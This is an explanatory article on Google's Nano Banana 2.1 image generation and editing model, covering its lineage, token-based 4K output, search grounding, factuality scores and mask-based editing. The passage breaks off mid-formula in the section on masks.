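# Nano Banana 2.1: Google's October 2026 image generation and editing model

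## What is Nano Banana 2.1, and what came before it?

Nano Banana 2.1 is a Google AI model that generates images from written descriptions and edits images people provide. Google released it on 6 October 2026 to succeed Nano Banana 2, which came out that February. It belongs to Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Most people use it through other products, such as the Gemini chat app or AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search.

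Google announced the model in a short post on X. *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's main claim that the model beats its earlier ones "across the board". Google said the gains were especially large in visual design, mask-based editing and subject consistency, and that they help people make more natural-looking images.

Visual design here means composition and finish, which matter in a poster or an advertisement. Mask-based editing lets a user mark part of a picture and change only that part. 杨 (2026) explains in *谷歌 AI 图像模型 Nano Banana 2.1 发布*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the user no longer has to regenerate the whole picture to alter a corner of it. Subject consistency means that a person or product keeps the same appearance through several edits or across a set of related images. *谷歌深夜偷袭OpenAI！白菜价打赢Pro* (2026), from the Chinese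 technology outlet 新智元, illustrates the earlier problem with a fashion shoot in which an AI-drawn fashion model wears ten outfits and the face starts to go wrong by the third.

On 16 November Google began moving Google Pics, a tool for making and editing images with plain-language commands, to the new model. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that the benefits include fewer edits that the user never asked for and cleaner lettering, which the October post had not mentioned. The lettering claim needs some care, since 新智元 lists small text among the model's remaining weaknesses, along with 3D reasoning and factual accuracy. "Across the board" is likewise Google's judgement of its own product, though voters on the public comparison site Arena have also placed 2.1 above its predecessor.

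### The basic concepts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes the Nano Banana models as "built on Gemini" on its product page, *Nano Banana*. The general Gemini model underneath an image model is called its base model, and it supplies the grasp of language and much of the knowledge about the world. If someone asks for a picture of a Lisbon street in 1900, any knowledge of period trams and clothing comes from the base model.

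Gemini models handle both text and images as tokens, the small units into which software divides input and output. A short English word is usually one token, and a long one may be several. Google sets its limits and prices in tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*, Nano Banana 2 accepts up to 131,072 tokens in one request, which is about the length of a novel.

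The model can work through a request in text before it draws, a step Google calls thinking. Suppose a user wants a picture of a dinner table with Ana opposite Ben and an empty chair by the door. With thinking, the model can work out the seating before it draws the scene rather than during drawing. Developers can set the thinking level of Nano Banana 2.1 to minimal, medium or high.

Some requests call for facts that the model may not have learned. SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about Nano Banana 2, gives the example of a user who wants a specific type of cloud, which requires some knowledge of meteorology to draw accurately. Search grounding lets the model fetch web pages or pictures from Google Search before it draws. For a lenticular cloud, it could use photographs as a guide.

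Users can also guide the model with reference images, which are pictures sent along with the written prompt to show it a particular person, object or style. For example, a shop might send a photograph of its own handbag to get a picture of that handbag on a fashion model's arm, since a written description would rarely be precise enough. Nano Banana 2.1 accepts up to 14 reference images, which 新智元 breaks down into ten of objects and four of people.

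A mask is the region that a user marks for editing. 新智元 gives the example of a user who wants to make the cup at the lower left of a picture red. If the user describes the change only in words, the model has to infer which cup they mean and redraw the entire picture, which may or may not preserve the rest. With a mask, the user circles the cup, and the model leaves everything outside the circle alone.

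Developers use the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. For example, a furniture shop could let customers upload a photo of their living room and see a sofa in it without opening a Google app. The developer's program specifies the model by its ID, gemini-nano-banana-2.1.

Much of what outsiders know about these models comes from model cards, in which a developer summarizes a model's design, tests, limits and safety measures. In its card for Nano Banana 2, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind warns that small text is often blurry at the lower 1K resolution and that the model sometimes confuses left and right. These warnings are useful, but Google chooses the tests in its cards and reports the results itself.

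### From the first Nano Banana to 2.1

Google has released five models under the Nano Banana name in about fourteen months.

| Model | Formal or API name | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | Image generation and popular photo editing in a fast model |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Stronger reasoning, more world knowledge, finer creative control |
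| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Preview 26 February 2026; general release late May | Many Pro features at Flash speed |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | About 30 June 2026 | Higher speed and lower cost |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | gemini-nano-banana-2.1 | 6 October 2026 | Better design, masked edits and subject consistency |

The first Nano Banana led several image-generation benchmarks at its release and went viral among consumers, who used it to edit pictures, according to Neowin's *Google launches Nano Banana 2*. With Nano Banana Pro, Google turned to more demanding work, using the reasoning and knowledge of a larger Gemini model to make images more accurate.

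Google tried to merge the two in Nano Banana 2. Raisinghani (2026), a Google DeepMind product manager, presented the model as "the best of both worlds" in the announcement, *Nano Banana 2*. Google also brought the newer features to far more people by opening the model to all Gemini users, paying or not, and making it the default in the Gemini app, AI Mode, the visual search tool Lens and the developer tools, according to Android Central's *Nano Banana 2 is now Google's default image generation model*. It could produce images from 512 pixels up to 4K. Fortin and Alessio (2026), in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, pitched it to developers as a way to make many images at a good price for the quality.

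Google has named two replacements for the original Nano Banana. Google Workspace's *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026) says that Nano Banana 2 replaced it in the Gemini app, but DeepLearning.AI's *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API* describes Nano Banana 2 Lite, released months later, as the intended replacement. The DeepLearning.AI article concerns developers who need many images quickly and cheaply, so Lite most likely replaced the original as the lowest-priced model.

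Sources also differ slightly on when Lite was released. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), is dated June, while 新智元 calls Lite a July model. A release around 30 June would fit both.

Flash and Pro, which appear in the models' formal names, are Google's labels for two lines of Gemini models. Flash models are smaller and designed for speed and low cost, while Pro models are larger, more expensive and meant for harder tasks. Flash-Lite is a cheaper tier below Flash. When Nano Banana 2 came out, DeepLearning.AI's *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* put its price at roughly half that of the flagship Pro. The gap in features had narrowed by then, because Google was giving the Flash model abilities it had previously kept for the paid one, as heise online's *Nano Banana 2 brings Pro features for free users* notes.

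Nano Banana 2.1 continues the Flash line, at half its predecessor's price per image. 新智元 emphasizes that this small Flash-class model beat Google's own flagship, Nano Banana Pro. Pro was already eleven months old when 2.1 appeared, which makes the result less surprising. It remains unclear how much better a Pro image model of the same generation would be.

### Which Gemini model is it built on?

Until October, each model had a nickname and a formal name that seemed to describe the model, with a Gemini version number, a size and the word "Image". For 2.1, Google used the nickname in the API name instead. Google's two main accounts of the model seem to differ on its origins. The API page calls 2.1 an update to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, the formal name of Nano Banana 2, while the model card lists Gemini 3.6 Flash as the base. 新智元 also gives Gemini 3.6 Flash as the base and notes that, under the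 old convention, the new model could have been called "Gemini 3.6 Flash Image".

Both statements can be true. "Update" can mean that 2.1 succeeds Nano Banana 2 in the product line and does the same jobs. 石井 (2026), in *Google画像生成AIモデル「Nano Banana 2.1」発表*, likewise reads the version number as a sign of an upgrade to Nano Banana 2. Google can change the base while keeping the product line. The two statements conflict only if "update" means that Google trained the finished Nano Banana 2 a little further.

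The version number in a model's formal name doesn't always match that of the model it was built on. Nano Banana 2 is formally named Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, but Google DeepMind gives its base as Gemini 3 Flash. The numbers do match for Nano Banana 2 Lite, or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, which Google built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

There is also some evidence that the base changed. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no information. Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Nano Banana 2, and 新智元 reports March 2026 for 2.1. Google could have moved the date by training the old model on newer material, but a fourteen-month difference fits a newer base, and the model card also suggests one.

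In the Nano Banana 2 model card, Google says almost nothing about architecture or training data and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card. If Google does the same for 2.1, a reader who takes "update to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image" literally would look for those details in the wrong document.

Google's pages for the earlier Nano Banana 2 also differ. Google DeepMind's model card gives an input limit of up to one million tokens and lists audio among the sources the model can comprehend, while Google Cloud's developer page sets the limit at 131,072 tokens and marks audio as unsupported. Perhaps the card describes what the underlying model can do and the developer page describes what the service allows. A similar difference would explain the two descriptions of 2.1, though Google has not offered that explanation.

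Google also has not explained how it got from one model to the other. It may have trained Gemini 3.6 Flash to make images from scratch, or it may have carried over data and methods from Nano Banana 2, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from a more capable base model rather than better training on images.

In September, gen-ai.news' *New Google Flow build now points to Nano Banana 2.1* (2026) reported a finding by the site TestingCatalog that a new build of Flow, Google's video-making tool, had replaced references to "Nano Banana 2.5 Flash" with "Nano Banana 2.1". gen-ai.news raised the possibility that 2.1 was a separate branch of the family, but its release as the direct successor to Nano Banana 2 makes a late name change more likely. Google has not said why it chose the lower number, which makes a move from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash look like a minor revision.

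## How does the model make an image, and how does it reach 4K?

Suppose a bakery sends Nano Banana 2.1 a photograph of its new rye loaf and a paragraph describing a poster, with the shop's name and opening hours, and asks for the poster at 4K. The model converts the photograph and the paragraph into tokens, works out the layout, generates tokens for the new image and turns those into pixels. Google has published a fair amount about the early steps but very little about the conversion to pixels, which probably matters most for fine detail.

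### What the model accepts

Every account of 2.1 lists text and images as inputs, but accounts differ on which other types it accepts. *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google* (Blanco, 2026), which cites Google's API documentation, also lists video and PDF files. 杨 also lists audio and video. *Nano Banana 2.1 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), on the price-comparison site ModelIndex.ai, lists only text and images.

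Audio is the most doubtful of these, because Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, a developer guide written before 2.1, rules out audio input for image generation. 杨 may have relied on a description of what the base model understands, like the one in the Nano Banana 2 card. A developer who wants to use a voice memo would be safer transcribing it first.

Video input is more plausible, because Nano Banana 2 already accepted it. A developer could upload a clip or give a YouTube link, and the model analyzed the frames for themes and key events before making a thumbnail, poster or infographic.

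Images use much more of the input limit than a short prompt does. Google Cloud counts 1,120 tokens for each image sent to Nano Banana 2, so 14 reference images take 15,680 tokens, about 12% of that model's input limit. The limit may be lower for 2.1. *Nano Banana 2.1 API Pricing & Speed* lists a context window, the most material a model can handle at once, of 65,536 tokens. Fourteen images would fill about a quarter of that if each still takes 1,120 tokens. The listed maximum output, 58,982 tokens, is nine-tenths of the window, so the site may have calculated it rather than copied it from Google.

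The developer can also choose the image's aspect ratio and resolution, and the model's thinking level. By default, Nano Banana 2 matches the aspect ratio of the input image, or makes a square image if there is no input image, and generates at 1K. It also returns text unless the developer requests only the image.

### How thinking works

In the Gemini 3 image models that preceded 2.1, thinking involves images as well as text. Google says the model can draw up to two interim images to test the composition and logic, and that the last image in the thinking stage is also the final one. For the bakery, a first attempt might put the opening hours across the crust, and the next might move them to an empty part of the table. Developers can retrieve the interim images and a summary of the reasoning. Google charges for thinking tokens, whether or not anyone views them, but not for the interim images.

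Nano Banana 2 had two thinking levels, minimal (the default) and high. Nano Banana 2.1 adds a medium level. Blanco, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that the level affects image quality.

None of Nano Banana 2's thinking levels turns thinking off completely, and according to the developer guide, users cannot disable it through the API. Google DeepMind refers to "Thinking on or off" on the model's API page, but "off" probably means the minimal level. The results that Google reports for 2.1 "without thinking" may also come from the minimal level.

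More thinking should help most when a prompt has many parts that must fit together, such as an infographic or a group of people in a set order. A portrait against a plain wall involves much less to work out. Higher thinking levels also take longer, so a developer making thousands of similar images would benefit from trying a few at each level first.

### How tokens become pixels

Doshi (2026) announced the base model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* on 21 July, eleven weeks before 2.1 came out.

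Google DeepMind says it trained Nano Banana 2 on its Tensor Processing Units, chips it designed for AI, using its JAX and Pathways software. It also mentions supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which ratings from people and automated critics steer the model. But it lists both as safety measures, so readers can infer little from them about how the model learned to make images.

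The card does not include details on how the model turns image tokens into pixels or whether a separate network does this. Google describes Nano Banana as Gemini's "native" image generation and contrasts it with Imagen, its dedicated image model, which it scheduled for shutdown in August 2026. Gemini therefore probably does not just write a description and pass it to Imagen. The design details below are inferences from how image generators generally work and from Google's published figures.

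One possibility is an autoregressive design, which produces an image one token at a time, much as a language model writes. Engineers first train an encoder that compresses pictures into tokens and a decoder that rebuilds pictures from them. The main model then learns to predict each token from the prompt and all the tokens before it. If c is the prompt and x₁ to xₙ are the image tokens, the probability of a whole image is

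p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c).

The model predicts the 501st image token from the bakery's prompt and the first 500 image tokens. The same network can handle words and pictures, so its understanding of "put the hours below the loaf" directly affects what it draws. But generating tokens in sequence is slow for large images, and an early mistake can affect everything after it.

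Diffusion works differently. During training, engineers add random noise to real pictures and teach a network to identify the noise. In the standard formula, the noisy picture at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where x₀ is the original, ε is the noise and aₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise increases. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Every step covers the whole picture, so the loaf and its shadow take shape together. Diffusion models produce convincing textures, but they need a good language model to guide them through a complicated request.

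Developers can also combine the two methods. An autoregressive model first generates fairly few tokens that determine the content and layout, and a diffusion decoder then produces the pixels. This combination seems to fit Nano Banana best, though the evidence is indirect.

Several details suggest at least part of the process is autoregressive. Google measures image output in tokens. Google Cloud lists temperature and top-p among Nano Banana 2's settings, and these normally control how randomly a model chooses its next token. Google also says that Nano Banana Pro can write a story with illustrations between the paragraphs in a single response, which is natural for a model that produces text and images in one sequence. None of this is conclusive. The tokens could just be a billing unit, and the two settings might affect only the text.

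### How the model reaches 4K

Nano Banana 2.1 makes images at 1K, 2K and 4K. The token counts below are Google Cloud's figures for Nano Banana 2, and the average number of pixels per token is for a square image.

| Size | Square image, in pixels | Output tokens | Pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5K | 512 × 512 | 747 | 351 |
| 1K | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,120 | 936 |
| 2K | 2,048 × 2,048 | 1,680 | 2,497 |
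| 4K | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,520 | 6,658 |

Google's developer guide lists different counts for Nano Banana 2, with 1,120 tokens at both 1K and 2K and 2,000 at 4K. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* gives the same figures for the Pro model, so the guide's figures may be a copying error. Prices support the counts in the table, because Nano Banana 2 costs $0.067, $0.101 and $0.151 at the three larger sizes, almost exactly the ratio of 1,120 to 1,680 to 2,520.

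Google probably kept the same token counts for Nano Banana 2.1 and halved the rate per token. This is the simplest explanation for the prices Blanco reports, $0.0336, $0.0504 and $0.0756, which are again in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.25.

However, prices can confirm only the ratio. *Nano Banana 2.1 API Pricing & Speed* lists output at $7.50 per million tokens. If that rate applied to images, a 1K image would take 4,480 tokens, four times the old count. The rate is more likely for text, since Google charges separately for text and image output on Nano Banana 2.

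A 4K image has 16 times as many pixels as a 1K image but, by the old token counts, only 2.25 times as many tokens, so each token covers about seven times as many pixels. If the model divided every image into patches of a fixed size, a 4K image would need 16 times as many tokens as a 1K image, or 17,920.

The counts are also suspiciously regular. They rise by half each time the width and height double, from 747 to 1,120 to 1,680 to 2,520, and they don't vary with the image's shape. A 1:8 strip at 1K measures 384 by 3,072 pixels, which is 12.5% more pixels than the square, but it still counts as 1,120 tokens. The counts seem to be set for billing rather than measured from what the network generates, so the real number of tokens could be quite different.

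If the token counts are real, most of the fine detail at 4K has to come from the decoder or from a separate network that enlarges the image. Google has not published how many possible tokens the model chooses from, but if the number is 65,536, each token carries 16 bits, and 2,520 tokens carry about 5 kilobytes. An uncompressed 4K square takes up about 50 megabytes, or 10,000 times as much. Images compress well, but 5 kilobytes is still very little for one this large.

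So the tokens could record that the loaf is dark, round and dusted with flour, but not the position of every crack in the crust. The decoder would fill in the cracks from what it learned about bread during training. Nano Banana Pro's 2K images have four times the pixels of its 1K images but use no more tokens, which also suggests that the decoder fills in detail. The argument is weaker if the tokens are lists of continuous numbers rather than choices from a fixed set, since each token could then hold much more information.

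When someone uses the model to sharpen an old photograph, the detail it adds to a distant face or a license plate may look convincing, but it would be a guess and could be wrong. This matters little in a picture of a loaf of bread, where any realistic crust will do.

The larger sizes are still useful, especially in print. In a 3:4 format, Nano Banana 2 makes a 4K picture of 3,584 by 4,800 pixels. At 300 dots per inch, a common printing standard, the bakery would get a poster of about 12 by 16 inches, while the 1K version would be about 3 by 4 inches. A 16:9 image in Google's 4K measures 5,504 by 3,072 pixels, about twice as many as a 4K television can display.

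### Panoramas and the missing 0.5K size

Nano Banana 2 introduced four very long aspect ratios (1:4, 4:1, 1:8 and 8:1). They suit website banners and tall infographics for scrolling on a phone. At 4K, an 8:1 picture is 12,288 pixels wide and 1,536 high.

Blanco lists better panoramas among the improvements in 2.1. A common fault in panoramas is tiling, where the image seems to be made of separate blocks. A street scene might have visible seams, or the same house might appear every few hundred pixels.

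Long images likely repeat themselves because most photographs have ordinary proportions, and a model trained on few long ones may fill the space with copies of a familiar composition. More panoramas in the training data would help. Seams likely appear because the decoder may process a large image in pieces that do not quite match at the edges, and overlapping the pieces would help. Google has not explained which problem it addressed.

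Nano Banana 2.1 seems to have dropped the 512-pixel size that Nano Banana 2 offered, as both Blanco and 杨 list only 1K, 2K and 4K. Developers used the small size for thumbnails and quick drafts, and programs that request it may need changing. The change should not cost developers more money. A 512-pixel image costs about 4.5 cents at Nano Banana 2's rate per token, while a 1K image from 2.1 costs 3.4 cents, and developers can shrink it afterwards.

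### Why small lettering is hard

Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2 lists blurry small text, long paragraphs and full pages of text among the model's weaknesses. Small text is hard partly because each letter has so few pixels. If the bakery's opening hours appear in letters ten pixels high, an "e" and a "c" may differ by a single row, so a misplaced pixel that would go unnoticed in the crust can change a word.

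The tokens may also be too coarse. At 1K, each one covers about 31 by 31 pixels. If the letters are ten pixels high and five wide, three rows of six fit in that area, so a single token would have to represent 18 letters. At 4K, the same letters are 40 pixels high and 20 wide, and each token covers about 82 by 82 pixels, or eight letters. The model therefore has more than twice as many tokens for the same text, and 16 times as many pixels. These figures are averages, and they assume that Google's token counts reflect what the network generates.

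Long passages are also more likely to contain a mistake, because the model could get any character wrong. Suppose it draws each character correctly 99.9% of the time. A 20-character headline would then be perfect in 98% of attempts, but a 1,000-character paragraph in only 37%. A higher resolution makes each error less likely, but longer text is still more likely to contain one.

Google recommends settling the wording before asking for an image that contains it, so that the model doesn't have to compose the text and draw it at the same time. The bakery should type out its exact hours rather than ask for "typical opening times", and it should choose 4K if the type is small. For a long list of ingredients, leaving a blank space and adding the text in a design program would be safer. The guide also names 15 languages in which the models perform best, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese.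 Many Chinese and Japanese characters have more strokes than a Latin letter, so they need more pixels to stay legible.

Blanco lists text among the improvements in 2.1, as Gangwar did for Google Pics. 新智元's warning about small text may still hold, because headlines can improve a lot while fine print remains unreliable. If the token counts have not changed, 2.1 has no more tokens for each letter at 1K than Nano Banana 2 had, so any improvement at that resolution must come from using them better.

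## Does looking things up in Google Search make the images more accurate?

Search grounding probably makes some images more accurate, especially infographics about recent events and pictures of subjects poorly covered in the model's training data. But Google has not published a test comparing the same model with search on and off, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helps.

### Why the model needs to look things up

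Nano Banana 2.1's knowledge stops at March 2026, though its model card reportedly lists January 2025 as a possible cutoff for some fields. Google DeepMind also gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Nano Banana 2 Lite, so Google may have added newer material in only some fields. Users can't easily tell which fields are out of date.

A sports website might want an infographic about the final of the 2026 men's World Cup, which took place in July. The model's training data may include the stadium and the date, which the organizers announced long before the match, but it can't include the score. Without search, the model may make one up. A chatbot can reply that it doesn't have the result, but an infographic about a final needs a score, and an invented 2–1 looks as convincing as a real one.

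The model may also draw centuries-old subjects inaccurately, such as a rare plant or a village church, because its training data may contain very few pictures of them. One of Google's sample prompts is for a detailed painting of a Timareta butterfly on a flower. If the training data includes few pictures of these butterflies, the model may draw a generic one with plausible but incorrect markings. Photographs from the web could help it get the markings right.

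### How the model searches

Search is off unless the developer adds the google_search tool to the request. This gives the model ordinary web search. To let it search for images too, the developer has to list image_search among the search types. A request can use either type or both. Nano Banana Pro can search the web but not images, and Nano Banana 2 Lite can't search at all.

According to Google, the model reads the prompt, determines whether a search would improve the answer, writes one or more queries and processes the results. In Google's example, a user asks a general Gemini model who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, and the model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". For the World Cup infographic, Nano Banana 2.1 might look up the score, then the goalscorers, then the attendance.

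Google charges for searches by the query, not by the image. Developers get 5,000 free searches a month, shared across all Gemini 3 and newer models, and then pay $14 per 1,000. At that rate, three searches cost 4.2 cents, more than the 3.4 cents for a 1K image.

The model decides whether to search, so turning search on does not guarantee that it will check anything. Skipping the search is often fine. For example, Google turns on search in a sample request for a children's infographic about photosynthesis, which a model could reasonably draw without it. Skipping it is riskier for facts that may have changed since the model was trained, such as a city's population or the holder of a sporting record. Asking for a search in the prompt should help, and Google does this in some of its own examples, including one that begins, "Use image search to find accurate images of a resplendent quetzal bird."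 Developers can also look at the queries in the response to see whether the model searched and for what.

### How the results shape the picture

An ordinary web search gives the image model text, but Google does not pass it any pictures from the search. The model can use the score and the goalscorers' names along with the user's prompt, and its thinking stage can decide where they go in the image. An article might mention that the stadium has an open roof, but the model would still have to draw the building from what it learned in training.

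Image search gives the model pictures from the web, which it uses as visual context, much as it uses reference images from a user. Photographs of the stadium could show the shape of the stands and the pattern of the outer wall, which are hard to describe in words. Google has not said how many pictures the model receives or how closely it follows them.

The two types of search work well together. Fortin and Alessio describe a demo app, Window Seat, that uses Nano Banana 2 to create realistic window views from around the world. Image search helps the model show what a place looks like, and live weather data determines whether it draws rain or sunshine.

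However, Google does not let 2.1 or Nano Banana 2 use real people's pictures from search, probably to make deceptive images harder to produce. So the World Cup infographic could name the winning goalscorer correctly but show the wrong face. The website would do better to supply its own photograph of the player as a reference image. *Developer Guide* (2026), a tutorial for Nano Banana 2, combines the two approaches in a travel brochure for Japan, using search for the setting and adding a real person to the scene.

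Google also lists better Search grounding among the improvements in 2.1 but doesn't explain what changed. The model might write better queries, choose better sources or copy details more faithfully, each of which would reduce a different kind of mistake.

### Which sources the user can see

When the model searches, the response includes its search queries, a block of related search suggestions and citations that link particular passages of text to web pages. In the Euro 2024 example, Google shows an Al Jazeera link for Spain's 2–1 win over England and a UEFA link for the statement that it was Spain's record fourth title.

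Developers who use image search must display the search suggestions. In August, Google's guide to an older method of calling the API also required apps to link to the web page that contained each source image, rather than only to the image file. If an app displayed the source image, one click on it had to take the user straight to that page. The October guide, which covers a newer method, leaves out these details and refers developers to the terms of service for the full requirements, so it's worth reading those terms before removing any links.

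The citations are less useful for images than for written answers because they are attached to the text that comes with the image. A reader can't click on a figure in an infographic to see its source, and the links are lost when someone saves the image and posts it elsewhere.

Developers can also lose the citations by accident, because requesting only the image removes the text and probably the citations attached to it. Google's sample request for a five-day San Francisco weather chart specifies only an image. Developers who want to check the model's facts should request both text and an image.

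### How accurate are the infographics?

新智元 reports that in the October results of Google's automated evaluation, 2.1 scored 0.521 for factual accuracy in infographics, nearly three times Nano Banana 2's 0.179 and about twice Nano Banana Pro's 0.265. 新智元 takes this to mean that 2.1 will make far fewer mistakes in educational pictures.

That is probably right, but 新智元 does not explain the scale. If 0.521 is the average share of facts that the model gets right, nearly half the facts in its infographics are wrong. If it is the share of infographics with no mistakes, the model gets a much larger share of individual facts right. For example, if each infographic contained ten facts and the model were equally likely to get any of them right, 2.1 would get about 94% of individual facts right, compared with 84% for Nano Banana 2 and 88% for Pro.

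It is also unclear exactly how Google graded the images. In its June model card for Nano Banana 2 Lite, Google DeepMind says it used a "single sided AutoRater" for factuality, meaning that an automated system graded one image at a time instead of comparing two. Google probably used something similar in October. Graders of this kind are usually AI models, which can check thousands of images cheaply but make mistakes. They may misread small lettering, and a grader with an old knowledge cutoff and no search access might mark the correct World Cup score as wrong.

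The most important detail missing from 新智元's report is whether search was on during the test. It gives the scores right after describing how 2.1 can search before drawing, which might suggest that search improved them. If search was off for every model, the improvement came from elsewhere, such as the newer training data or the stronger base model. If it was on only for 2.1, the test gave the new model an advantage that Nano Banana 2 could also have had. If every model used search where it could, the scores compare the products more fairly but still don't show how much search contributed.

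### What the February test adds

Some evidence comes from an earlier model, Nano Banana 2. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), its preference score for infographic factuality is 1114 with thinking, web search and image search, and 1074 in its plain version. These scores seem to come from people choosing between pairs of images. If so, by the usual formula, a 40-point lead means people would choose the version with thinking and search over the plain one about 56% of the time.

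The thinking and search settings changed together, so search may not account for all 40 points. The card's other tests give a rough idea of how much the two settings help when factual accuracy matters less.

| Test of Nano Banana 2 | Plain version | With thinking and search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics (factuality) | 1074 | 1114 | +40 |
| Editing with 1–3 input images | 1016 | 1037 | +21 |
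| General editing | 1047 | 1065 | +18 |
| Changing the style | 1031 | 1045 | +14 |
| Visual quality | 1129 | 1140 | +11 |
| Editing objects and surroundings | 1018 | 1029 | +11 |
| Editing characters | 1049 | 1056 | +7 |
| Overall preference | 1073 | 1079 | +6 |
| Creative editing | 1031 | 1023 | −8 |

Infographics gained by far the most, while the other eight tests gained an average of 10 points. This would make sense if search helped with facts, since looking things up should do little for a request to turn a photograph into a watercolor. But thinking may also help infographics more than other images, since they have many parts to arrange. To separate the two effects, Google would need to test the model with thinking on and search off.

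The February and October tests rank the older models differently. In February, Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search scored 1114 (±14) and Pro scored 1102 (±13), so the two were roughly tied. In October, Pro was clearly ahead, 0.265 to 0.179. Google may have run Nano Banana 2 without search in October, which would fit the February results, where Pro beat the plain version by 28 points. But different prompts or a different grading method could also have changed the order, so this is only weak evidence for that explanation.

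People and automated graders may also reward different things. Someone comparing two infographics may choose the one that looks clearer or more professional without checking every figure, so an image could win even if both contain mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* also lists factuality and infographics among the areas that human evaluators judged. Good design would have less effect on an automated grader with a list of correct answers, which might be why the gap between models was so much larger in October.

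The factuality scores Google reports come from its own tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the prompts and grading rules. A public benchmark would make Google's claims easier to check. In the February card, Google mentions one, GenExam, and explains that experts rated images for tasks in particular subjects, but the results don't include a GenExam score.

### What search cannot fix

The model can find a source that is wrong, and it could copy the mistake into the image. An early match report might credit a goal to a striker when officials later record it as an own goal. Two news sites might give different attendance figures when an infographic has room for only one. In image search, a photograph of a butterfly may have the wrong species in its caption, or it may be AI-generated, with markings that no real butterfly has.

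Citations help people find such errors, but they may be incomplete. With the older API method, Google returns only the top three web sources behind an image. If the model took facts from five pages, the source of a mistake might not be on the list.

A correct source can also become outdated. The San Francisco weather chart shows the forecast at the time of the search, and it won't change when the forecast does. An image like this needs a visible date, and the publisher has to replace it when the information changes.

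The model may also find the right facts but draw them incorrectly. It could put the winning team's flag beside the losing team's score, or draw a shorter bar for 60% possession than for 40%. Nano Banana 2's trouble with small text and with left and right could cause such errors too. Better search results would not fix these errors, because the model already has the correct information.

For an important infographic, the sports website could have an editor check the facts before the model draws anything, and make any charts in a spreadsheet, which calculates the length of each bar. The editor would still need to check the finished image against the sources, because the score could be correct in the accompanying text but reversed in the picture.

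## How do masks and reference images control an edit?

Nano Banana 2.1 offers three ways to request a small edit, such as correcting one number in an infographic without changing anything else. Users can describe the change in words, mark the area to edit, or supply reference images that show what the result should look like. People often combine these methods. All three guide the model, but Google has not published any guarantee that the rest of the picture will stay exactly the same.

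### Describing the change in words

The simplest edit needs only a picture and an instruction. In one of Google's examples, the user sends a photograph of a living room and asks the model to replace the blue sofa with a brown leather chesterfield and leave the rest of the room unchanged. Google calls this "semantic masking" because the user describes the region in words instead of drawing it.

The model has to identify the object the user means and find its edges. In Google's example, a brown chesterfield replaces a blue sofa while the pillows and lighting stay the same, so the model has to separate the pillows from the sofa. A chesterfield has a different shape from most modern sofas, and if its back is lower than the old sofa's, the model must generate the strip of wall that was hidden. The blue sofa may also cast a faint blue tint on a pale floor, and following the lighting instruction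 literally would leave that tint under the brown sofa.

Edits described in words tend to go wrong when the description fits more than one thing. "The brass lamp by the window" is safer than "the lamp on the left" because Nano Banana 2 had trouble with left and right. The model may also change things the prompt doesn't mention, so Google's template for these edits specifies the one element to change and includes an instruction to preserve the style, lighting and composition.

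A user called ibexdream got good results from this kind of edit, according to 新智元. The user first had 2.1 draw a banknote showing an old philosopher whose hair turns into a maze, then asked it to change the serial number and the small text at the sides, put a banana in the philosopher's hand as a telephone, and add a ribbon with a slogan. 新智元 reports that the maze, robe and beard stayed the same. The article describes this test in its passage on masks but doesn't mention a marked region, so ibexdream probably used words alone. The comparison was also by eye, so small changes to the maze could have gone unnoticed.

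### Marking the region

In traditional editing software, a mask is a separate image file that lines up with the photograph, typically white where the software may make changes and black where it may not. "Mask" can also mean a mark the user draws on the photograph itself, such as a red circle around a cup. The model then receives the circle as part of the image and has to treat it as an instruction, not part of the scene.

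Nano Banana 2.1 seems to rely on words and drawn marks. In the sofa example, the developer's request contains a photograph and a sentence, with no field for a mask file. Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2 groups masked editing with "doodle" editing and lists "persistent ink" as a weakness of both. Ink can remain in the finished picture only if it was in the image the model received, so at least some of these edits used drawn marks. Google has not explained whether its apps process a user's circle before passing it to the model.

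A developer could still send a black-and-white mask as an extra image and explain it in the prompt. But the model would probably treat it like any other reference image, and nothing would confine the edit to the white area.

Marking a region doesn't fully specify an edit. A loose circle around a cup may include some tablecloth and the edge of a plate, so the prompt still has to say "make the cup red." Google DeepMind warned that Nano Banana 2 followed instructions only partly in these edits. For example, it might have recolored the cup but failed to remove a spoon as the user had also asked, or left a trace of the circle on the tablecloth.

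### Does everything outside the mask stay the same?

With a separate mask file, software can guarantee that it does. For each pixel, the software calculates

final = m × new + (1 − m) × original,

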